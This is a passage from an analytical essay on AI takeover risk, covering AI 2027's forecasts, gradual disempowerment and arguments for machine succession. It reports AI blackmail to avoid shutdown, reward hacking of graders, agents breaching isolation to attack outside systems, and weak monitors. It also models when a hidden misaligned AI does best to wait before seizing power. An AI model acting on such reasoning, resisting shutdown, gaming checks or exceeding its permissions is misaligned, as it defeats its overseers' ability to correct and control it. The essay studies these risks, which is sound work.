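The power output of the 2035 satellites is not stated, but it can be estimated from their mass. A trillion tonnes of satellites like Starmind's, at 4 tonnes for every 250 kilowatts, would supply about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is six times the Type I level and gives a K of 1.08. Reaching that level from humanity's present energy use takes between 11 and 12 doublings. To fit these between the end of 2028 and 2035, the AI would have to double its energy supply every six or seven months, much faster than Binder's estimates for the early years of a robot economy.

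The dates before that are even harder to believe. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy has already filled its zones and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030. Solar panels on a tenth of the ocean would supply 65 times as much power as humanity uses now. But the scenario also describes an economy whose doubling time falls from 20 years to seven or eight months. At that rate, the zones would be making about four million robots a month in early 2030, roughly four times the number of cars the United States builds in a month, and would not need large parts of the ocean.

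The physical expansion in the race ending is therefore probably several years too fast. This barely weakens the warning about control, because people in the scenario lose control in December 2027, when almost none of the robots exist and humanity's K value has hardly changed.

### How the forecast has held up

Lifland and his co-authors never claimed that events would follow their scenario exactly. He said in a 2026 podcast episode, AXRP's *50*, that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be, and that vaguer predictions are more likely to come true. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match humans at most mental work, but that it would more likely than not take longer. They also admit that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could fix the AI's goals.

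They have graded their own predictions several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a leading company would have AI that could replace all its programmers by mid-2027. The update also lists some predictions that missed. China has apparently not merged its AI companies into a national project, American companies are less secure than predicted, and a survey the authors had chosen showed no growth in public concern about AI.

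The newest assessment is more alarming. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace human AI researchers entirely will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. In August, the same measure lagged behind most of the others, so the jump depends heavily on one new estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

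In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such forecasts rely too much on tests that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, this gap widened between June and October. But METR's estimate is about Anthropic, which has published less detail, and Naam uses little data from that company. Naam and METR could both be right if the companies differ, or if AI speeds up research without being able to finish long projects alone.

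Other forecasters have moved towards the scenario's predictions without fully accepting them. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, found after a year that many of the predictions were "scarily close" to reality. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. So far, events have mainly tested the predictions about software, computing and business. Those about robots, secret bargains and takeover are for later years, so the accuracy of the early predictions supports them only indirectly.

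### The argument without the story

The case for worrying about takeover does not depend on OpenBrain or on any particular date. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human ability at planning, persuasion, research and engineering.
2. Some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so some of these systems will try to take it.
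4. Industry will no longer need human workers, so people will not be able to stop the machines by refusing to work.

All four premises have to be true. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all four at 24%.

Few critics deny that AI could ever exceed human ability, and most of the dispute is about when. FutureSearch expected delays from research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Recent experience favours earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. But leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Faster progress than expected over 18 months does not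 guarantee that it will continue, especially in politics or engineering, where AI gets slower and less reliable feedback than in programming.

Whether training would produce unintended goals is more controversial. Some people used to argue that it probably would, because many different goals would produce good behaviour in training and only a few of them are the ones the designers wanted. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained neural networks fail on new examples. Far more possible networks fit their training examples and fail on new ones than succeed at both, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. This is a strong objection to the counting argument but not to *AI 2027*, which relies on a fault in the training itself. If graders reward answers that merely look right, a system that learns exactly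 what they reward will learn to give answers that look right, even when they are wrong.

Companies can correct this kind of fault when they notice it. The danger is greatest in work that people cannot check, such as a thousand-page safety analysis written by a system that understands the subject better than they do.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow questioned the premise about power in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to work out how an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave. It would favour keeping its options open and preserving its current desires, but he found no general tendency to gather resources or improve itself. He concluded that the usefulness of power gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Bales's point about limited goals also supports this conclusion, because a system with a small task and a short deadline has little use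 for great power.

Companies do not choose their AI systems' goals at random. They want systems that can complete long, open-ended projects, for which information, money and computing power are nearly always useful. *AI 2027* suggests that a system rewarded often enough for acquiring these things might come to value them for their own sake, much as a person who earns money for a purpose can end up wanting the money itself. Nobody has shown that this happens on the scale the argument requires. Still, a single very capable system with open-ended goals might be enough for AI to seize power.

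Machines are furthest from making human workers unnecessary. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time factories take to build. In the scenario, AI becomes vastly more intelligent inside data centres before it has to deal with factories. If that is right, dangerous AI could arrive despite slow construction, and for perhaps several years it would be more capable than people but still need them.

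Even if all four premises are true, loyal AI systems might protect people from disloyal ones. The race ending gives two reasons to doubt this. The monitoring systems are too weak to understand what they monitor, and the American and Chinese systems find it easier to bargain with each other than to fight. Much depends on whether the same fault affects every powerful system at once. Companies using similar training methods could easily make the same mistake, but one strong and loyal system could change the outcome, as it does in the slowdown ending.

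### Why an AI would wait for its own power stations

While AI systems still depend on people for electricity and chips, a system that attacked people would cut off its own supplies. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could attempt a coup at the end of 2027 but prefers to wait, partly because people could probably still "pull the plug" and partly because they have nuclear weapons.

A system that wants to expand into space would lose almost nothing by waiting, but it could lose everything in a failed coup. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each year of delay would put less than one galaxy beyond the reach of its probes.

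An AI system that waits to seize power mainly risks that people will discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of seizing power today, when people run industry, and a 90% chance in five years, when robots do.

| Chance each year that people shut the system down | Chance of seizing power if it waits five years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 29% |
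| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 7% |

If the risk of a shutdown is below about 36% a year, the system does better by waiting. Above that, it does better by acting at once, although it will probably fail. Careful monitoring and frequent replacement would therefore make early, clumsy attempts more likely, and people could survive these and learn from them. A company that ran one system for years and rarely examined it would be more likely to notice nothing wrong until robots had taken over the factories.

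This reasoning makes the theory of AI takeover hard to test, because a dangerous system that is waiting to act behaves as well as a safe one. Critics can fairly complain that good behaviour never seems to count against the theory. Researchers can partly answer them by examining a system's internal workings, or by putting it in situations where misbehaviour would appear to benefit it.

The risk of a takeover therefore depends more on how much of the supply chain still needs people than on how much energy a civilisation uses. A Type I civilisation that needed human technicians to run its chip factories might be safer than one using only as much energy as we do today, but with robots running every mine, power station and factory. People who wanted to climb the scale while keeping a veto could automate solar farms and construction first, and chip-making and the electricity grid last.

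### What present systems have done

In June 2025 Anthropic published a controlled test of 16 models from several companies. Each model handled a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately given the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The test is therefore good evidence that models can think of using threats to protect themselves, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often they would.

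*AI 2027* mentions a case from the same year that involved no invented story. OpenAI's researchers found that one of their models had been cheating the program that graded it during training. They caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The model pursued the score instead of the task its makers intended. In the scenario, the same kind of fault produces Agent-4's goals.

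A much more serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, could break into computers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible.

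METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They pursued this ordinary aim by attacking a company that had nothing to do with their task. This supports the premise about unintended goals. It also gives some support to the premise about power, since the agents sought access to other people's computers as a means to an end. Hundreds of them also cooperated without instructions from people, which critics of takeover scenarios might have thought unlikely.

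More capable models may do this more often. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. With some of its safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the public uses Astra with its safeguards on.

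This is still a long way from a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and they controlled no power stations, factories or weapons. According to METR, they were mainly pursuing a test score, not lasting power. To take over, a system would have to hide a much larger plan for months or years, maintain its supply of chips and electricity, and defeat governments that tried to stop it.

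According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in late 2026 that a takeover could happen within six to 12 months. Zvi considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. Robots will not be able to run heavy industry by then, so an AI that took power that soon would have to persuade, pay or threaten human workers to keep them at their jobs. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 begins in much the same way, by making itself indispensable to officials.

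### When people give the orders

People who control obedient AI could also use it to seize power. Until now, anyone overthrowing a government has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Senior civil servants refused to carry out the new leaders' orders, a general strike cut off the city's electricity, gas and water, and the coup collapsed within a week. If AI had done the officials' work and robots had run the power stations, the strike would have had little effect.

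*AI 2027* describes two ways someone could use AI to seize power. A few executives or security staff could train their company's AI to be secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve customers and the government. The AI would then build the same loyalty into its successors, until secretly loyal systems ran offices, factories and armies. Alternatively, a person could use an official position. A president could claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief, or a chief executive whose orders the AI already followed could tell it to make the next generation loyal to him personally. *AI 2027* suggests that the chief executive's order might not even be illegal.

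The new ruler might keep elections, because AI could influence voters so effectively that he wouldn't need to falsify the count. He would also no longer need the supporters who helped him take power, since machines that obey him could replace them. Most dictators have had to share wealth and influence with generals and officials who might otherwise remove them. A ruler with an automated army and economy could ignore everyone else, and almost all of humanity would be subordinated to one person.

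Solving alignment does not prevent any of this, because an aligned system does what its designers or users intend, and they may intend to seize power. It could even make a coup more tempting. In the scenario, some people who consider a coup hold back partly because they fear the AI might betray them, and they would lose that fear if they knew it would obey. But the methods that reveal an AI's hidden goals would also make it harder to hide a secret loyalty from the rest of the company.

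A company able to make AI loyal to a person could very likely also make it loyal to the law. It could train military systems to refuse to take part in coups, and research systems to refuse to secretly change their successors' goals. Alignment makes such rules workable, but the people with the authority to choose them may be the ones the rules most need to restrain.

The slowdown ending leaves this problem unsolved. Its committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard for any one of them to plot alone but does not stop them from acting together against everyone else. If 20 people controlled a Type I civilisation's energy, each one's share would be 25 times what all of humanity uses today.

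*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up this ending as an "irreversible concentration of power", but the scenario leaves the outcome open. Committee members who believed in democracy might alert Congress or the press, and a divided committee might share its power rather than defend its privileges in public. Members who wanted to keep control might remove the others first, especially if they feared that a freer society would investigate how they came to power. According to the scenario, the members would likely know by 2030 whether their hold on power was secure, and the decisive struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, before the first settlers left for space.

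## Humans losing influence gradually, without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without an AI system or a committee deciding to take power, as happens in the takeover scenarios. In the paper's view, economies, cultures and governments have mostly served people because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

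Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and steadily lose influence over culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or keep basic freedoms despite the machine economy's wealth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on machines alone does not meet this condition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the right to change the rules.

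### Three systems that need people

Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who don't know her. They serve her because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. If AI replaces that work, the money goes elsewhere, and most of the economy's effort goes with it.

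Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave people no harder tasks to move on to. They expect companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks, because a firm whose staff check everything will be slower than its rivals. AI systems are also easy to copy, and employers face fewer taxes and rules when they use AI than when they hire people. Students and firms may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire soon, which would speed up the replacement of human workers.

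Workers could be earning more than ever shortly before employers stop needing them, so wages might give no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues analyse culture using a theory that treats ideas, customs and beliefs as things that spread by being copied, somewhat like genes. Until now, every copy has needed a human host, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to culture themselves, so a belief could keep spreading even if it harmed everyone who held it.

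A small example comes from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

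Human culture could also flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little effect on the countries they live in.

Governments have needed people, most obviously to pay taxes and serve in armies. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed rulers to give their subjects more of a say. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and strikers and civil servants defeated the Kapp Putsch by refusing to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies, policed with machines and let AI draft its laws would need far less cooperation from people. It could still hold elections, but politicians might depend on AI to understand the law and decide what to change.

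Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when most Saudis and Omanis live fairly well. Saudi Arabia and Oman are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens' work, which a fully automated country could not do.

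### How one loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these systems corrects another, as people usually expect, it can move the problem instead of solving it. If companies stop paying workers, for example, the government can tax the companies and support the workers, but this moves the problem from the economy to the state. The government no longer needs the workers' taxes, so they lose influence over it while depending on its payments to live, which gives it more power over them.

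Companies can also use their profits to change laws and public opinion. The tobacco industry did this for decades with human lobbyists and advertisers. An AI industry would have far more money and better tools for persuasion, and some of its customers would see its products as friends or partners and want to protect them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values that guide how they vote and regulate. On this account, distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics leads to weak regulation, and weak regulation leads to more AI in culture. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the only source it cites for this is a 2014 essay, which predates most of the events people usually have in mind.

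The links between the three systems could also help people keep control. Voters who still have power can tax AI companies, and people with money can pay for honest news. Kulveit and colleagues expect human control to decline because everywhere, whoever replaces people with AI gains an advantage over whoever does not. How quickly this happens depends on how strong the competition is, which they do not estimate.

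### Why obedient machines do not prevent it

Suppose a thousand landowners each tell an AI system to earn as much as possible from their land, and solar panels pay ten times as much as wheat. Every system obeys and leases the land for panels. Food becomes scarce and expensive, although no one asked for that. A landowner who kept growing wheat would lose most of her income and hardly change the price of bread.

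Training the systems to obey more faithfully would not help, because they already do what their users want. The landowners need an agreement or a law that binds all of them. People have solved many problems of this kind, such as overfishing and air pollution, but have failed to solve many others. Binding rules work only while lawmakers have the power and a reason to act.

AI systems may also be loyal to an institution rather than to anyone in it. An AI that ran a tax office could follow the office's rules perfectly while the minister in charge understood less of its work each year. The minister would still sign the decisions, much as the British king signs laws he did not choose.

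Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers this kind of handover the default outcome even if developers make AI loyal to its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that it could begin before AI works alone, when people have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants subtly changed what the teams produced, and the teams were still cheaper or faster, important work would drift away from what people value while humans remained nominally involved.

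### What survival would cost a Type I economy

Kulveit and colleagues warn that machines could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that human extinction could follow. Energy is the smallest problem of the three. At today's average of 2,500 watts each, 8 billion people use 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is 0.2% of a Type I economy's 10¹⁶ watts. Whoever controlled the rest would lose little by letting people keep that much.

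Food is more demanding because farms use so much sunlight. Solar panels on all the world's farmland would produce 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 17% of a Type I economy's power. If the machines got their energy from solar panels on the ground, people who wanted to keep their farms would have to pay about as much as panels on that land could earn, or roughly a sixth of the economy's income.

People could give up the fields and grow food indoors under lamps. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If 2% of the lamps' electricity ended up as food, each person would need another 5,000 watts, or 0.4% of the economy's power for everyone together. Including their other energy use, people could live at about today's standard on 0.6% of the total, but they would lose the countryside.

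People would need to secure this 0.6% through ownership, taxes or legal rights.

### When humans own much of the capital

Suppose that people own 99% of today's capital. The other 1% belongs to companies that AI runs for their own growth, and no human owner can claim the profits. These companies reinvest everything and double in size every year. People earn the same return but spend part of it. If each owner's share of the energy matches its share of the capital, the results are as follows.

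| Share of returns that people reinvest | Years until the economy reaches Type I | Human share of the economy | Human-owned power compared with humanity's use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 98% | 490 times |
| 50% | 15 | 35% | 180 times |
| 20% | 16 | 1.7% | 9 times |

People become much richer in every row, but those who reinvest only 20%, roughly the share of output invested today, can no longer afford to keep the farmland. Land on Earth is limited and goes to the highest bidder, so whether people can buy it depends on their share of total wealth. Whether they can buy energy, which the economy can keep producing, depends more on the absolute amount of wealth they own.

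If the people in the second row carried on for another 16 years, their share would fall to 0.2%. They would still be extremely rich, owning over five times as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, but they would have almost no influence on what the economy did.

These results depend on the 1% that no human owns. If only people could legally own things, and they really controlled what they owned, the human share would stay at 100%, though very few people might own most of it.

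### When they own little

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Robots soon do most of the producing and buying. Humans become a minority of customers and voters, and only the few who own robots still matter economically.

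Such a change would require courts or parliaments to let robots own property and vote, so people would have an obvious chance to refuse. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a legal analysis that rejects giving AI systems legal personality or tax status and would keep tax obligations with their owners. A company that AI runs for inattentive shareholders is harder to prohibit, because its legal owners are human.

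Most people could also end up owning little simply because they own little now. They live mainly on wages, and if those stopped, somebody would have to give them money or assets.

### When taxes or rights protect a share

A tax that gave people 1% of a Type I economy's power would provide 12,500 watts per person, five times what people use today. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calculates that when nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, income equality depends mainly on the tax rate on capital. At a rate close to 100%, everyone could share the proceeds equally even if a small group owned everything.

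According to the same analysis, owners would have a reason to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than the economy. This could look harmless because the payments would still be growing. If they started at 10% of output and doubled once for every two doublings of the economy, they would be 22 times as large after the economy had doubled nine times, but would make up only 0.44% of output. That is less than the 0.6% needed for today's energy use and indoor food.

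What governments tax also matters. *Position* proposes that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that a token tax will eventually become almost useless, because AI services will earn a shrinking share of income if hardware or human input remains scarce. A tax on energy use would stay useful for longer as a civilisation moves up the Kardashev scale, since every machine needs energy and inspectors can measure how much it uses.

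Another approach, universal basic capital, would give every citizen a stake in the machines themselves. The stake would grow with the economy without an annual vote on payments. People could sell it to get through a bad year, so a fund that held it for them permanently would protect them better.

Taxes, funds and property all depend on a government willing to enforce them. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has no other income if those stop. Automation would therefore make people more dependent on the state at a time when the state needed them less.

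### Would the owners lose too?

The most detailed case against this argument is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to these owners. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. He also argues that people with money will decide which films, news and companions AI produces, and so keep their influence over culture.

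Davidson finds it especially hard to see how heads of government and AI company bosses could lose power if their AI was honest, because it would warn them and only a few dozen people would have to agree on a response. He accepts that most people could lose their influence while this group kept its own. He thinks extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that developers have successfully aligned. In *Gradual disempowerment*, an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, another critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since companies today mostly work for their owners' benefit.

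This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. But people who own no shares would be subordinated whether AI systems or a few dozen humans made the decisions, and the route that Davidson accepts requires no coup.

The owners themselves may be less secure than he suggests. Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares them to the landowners who dominated Britain before the Industrial Revolution. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Millidge uses the aristocracy's loss of power to entrepreneurs to show that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. Factories grew while the supply of land stayed fixed. Similarly, people who owned all of today's capital but none of the new machinery would own only 0.2% of a Type I economy.

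In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses an argument that each person's share of the world's wealth would instead stay where it was when AI took over. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, the argument goes, everyone will earn the same return. But equal returns keep these shares fixed only if everyone also saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets. Ordinary savers often cannot invest in private companies while these are growing fastest.

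Britain's aristocrats still own a third of the country, according to an estimate from the magazine *Country Life* repeated in TLIO's *The UK's 50 biggest landowners revealed*. The figure is rough, but it shows that a class can keep land and titles long after losing its function. The aristocrats kept much less of their influence. The House of Lords lost its power to block most laws permanently in 1911, and farming now makes up less than 1% of British output. It also helped the aristocrats that the people who overtook them lived under the same property laws and wanted to keep those laws. In France, by contrast, revolutionaries took much of the nobility's land.

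### Advisers that people ignore

Honest AI advisers would be a strong protection if people listened to them. They could explain a complicated law, warn that a policy would eventually leave voters powerless, and negotiate with other people's advisers. Nobody has had help of this kind before, so past failures to cooperate may be a poor guide to the future.

One commenter in the *Gradual disempowerment* discussion doubts that AI advisers can supply wisdom their users lack. If a person doesn't want to question a cherished belief, an AI that respects this preference will leave the belief alone, even when that belief leads to disaster. A developer could train the AI to challenge people for their own good, but the developer would then be deciding what is good for them, and many customers might choose a more agreeable product.

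Davidson describes a similar scenario while trying to make the best case for the view he rejects. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of others that adapt their systems for particular customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Some still use truthful systems, but everyone else takes their warnings as personal attacks. Businesses that hand more control to AI do better, and their owners adopt beliefs that justify it. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, though his version assumes the AI is somewhat misaligned.

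The discussion also quotes Paul Christiano on what happens when people care less about the future than AI does. Suppose AI controls 1% of resources and spends all of it on shaping the future, while humans control 99% and spend a tenth of theirs. AI then has about 9% of the influence over the future instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss. But if AI reinvests more of its income than people do, as in the 50% and 20% rows of the table, the loss grows every year.

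### Will people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that gradually becomes powerless with hardly any opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects workers who lose their jobs to AI to be better at organising, because many will be highly educated. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to organise in its defence.

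He thinks the greatest disruption might come from people reacting to the prospect of powerful AI, before it exists. This could cause a sudden change of course in any direction, which a forecast based on smooth trends would miss.

Resistance makes an uninterrupted decline in human influence less likely, but it can fail. The machine-breakers did not stop the spread of factories, and strikes become weaker as AI takes over more jobs. Protest would therefore be most effective early, while most people still have work, but they would also have less reason to be angry then.

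Jedlička also objects that countries differ too much for a single worldwide outcome. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more, while China's government controls both companies and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some countries might hold back, but fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had lost the most influence.

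Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason for hope, because people could study the problem as it appeared and use AI to help solve it. This is reasonable if the process takes generations, but in the table, people who reinvest a fifth of their returns go from owning almost everything to owning 1.7% in 16 years, while getting richer throughout.

### The evidence so far

AI companies are quickly handing work to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI developer is also likely to adopt AI faster than a hospital or a steelworks. The increase is good evidence that a company can delegate much of its skilled work within months, but it does not show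 that Anthropic's staff have lost the ability to stop or redirect that work.

In the wider economy, the effect is limited mostly to the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. Companies may be using AI for tasks they once gave beginners, which would fit Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that firms will invest less in human skills. But cuts in hiring for other reasons could also fall hardest on the young, so the gap alone does not show that AI caused it.

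Neither result measures influence. People could lose many jobs and still control governments through elections, or keep their jobs while AI made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content people still create, and for government, how complex laws have become and how often AI helps write or apply them. Nobody yet knows at what level of any of these measures the loss of influence would become irreversible.

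### Remedies without a complete plan

Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing its revenue. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because following them means giving up some of the benefits of AI. The more benefits companies and countries have to give up, the harder they will try to get round the rules.

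They also want to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and scientific results that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests. A delegate could follow thousands of decisions that its user had no time to read about. It would help only if institutions had to consider its arguments and it put its user's interests ahead of those of the company that sold it.

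Rose Hadshar, Davidson's co-author on *The Industrial Explosion*, also suggested in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that people should have AI tools to help them make sense of events, and that several branches of government should have access to the best systems. A parliament with AI as good as the president's could check what the president's AI told it. This would mainly prevent a few people from gathering power, which Davidson considers the more likely danger, but it would also help a government notice if it was losing control of its own machines.

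Kulveit and colleagues think the other proposals depend on "ecosystem alignment", which is the least developed. It means finding out how a whole society of people, companies, governments and AI systems can keep serving human interests. This research field barely exists. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and include themselves.

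## Handing the future to machines on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that nobody chooses, but some scientists and writers think humans should give up that influence deliberately. They believe that intelligent machines are better suited than humans to carry civilisation beyond the Earth, and that humans should be proud to have built them. Some argue from evolution, others from the history of the universe or the laws of physics.

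### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988), where he looked forward to a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Moravec starts his argument by noting that people pass on genes through DNA and culture through example, language, books and machines. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he adds that culture already holds far more information than genes. He argues that once robots can think, do research and build more robots, culture will no longer need human bodies. He concludes that these robots would be humanity's children, and that humanity would lose little, since libraries could keep a record of its biology.

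The amount of information something contains is weak evidence of its importance. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, which is smaller than a high-definition film. Yet our capacity to feel pain or love a child comes largely from the genome, so a robot could inherit every book about grief and still be unable to grieve.

Moravec planned for machines to expand into the universe while people kept the Earth as a nature preserve, paid for from space. In his *The Age of Robots* (1993), human voters tax robot companies and live on the proceeds. Robots have no vote, and their designers build the law into them so that they want to obey it. Anyone who wishes to become a machine must give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, the income and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a home there.

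Moravec expects humans to keep formal control of what happens on Earth, but he also expects the companies to know their customers well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Humans would have no control in space, where former humans, and machines whose parent companies had failed, would redesign themselves as they liked. Their neighbours would probably consume those that fell behind for materials and energy.

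Two years later, Moravec seemed much less confident that the preserve would last. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview by Platt for *Wired*, he expected the machines in space to use all the available solar energy, which would make them a Type II civilisation, and eventually to want the Earth as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". He refused to call this a demise, because the robots would be "a continuation of us".

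### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, argues first that succession will happen and then that people should welcome it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four premises for the first claim:

1. No government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
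3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four premises, but the first and last are open to doubt. Governments that cannot agree on everything might still agree to limit advanced chips. The most intelligent people do not usually run countries, although a large enough gap in intelligence could matter more, as it does between humans and chimpanzees.

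Sutton bases his case for welcoming succession on a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds would be the next great stage because their makers would understand them and could change them, and these minds could then design others.

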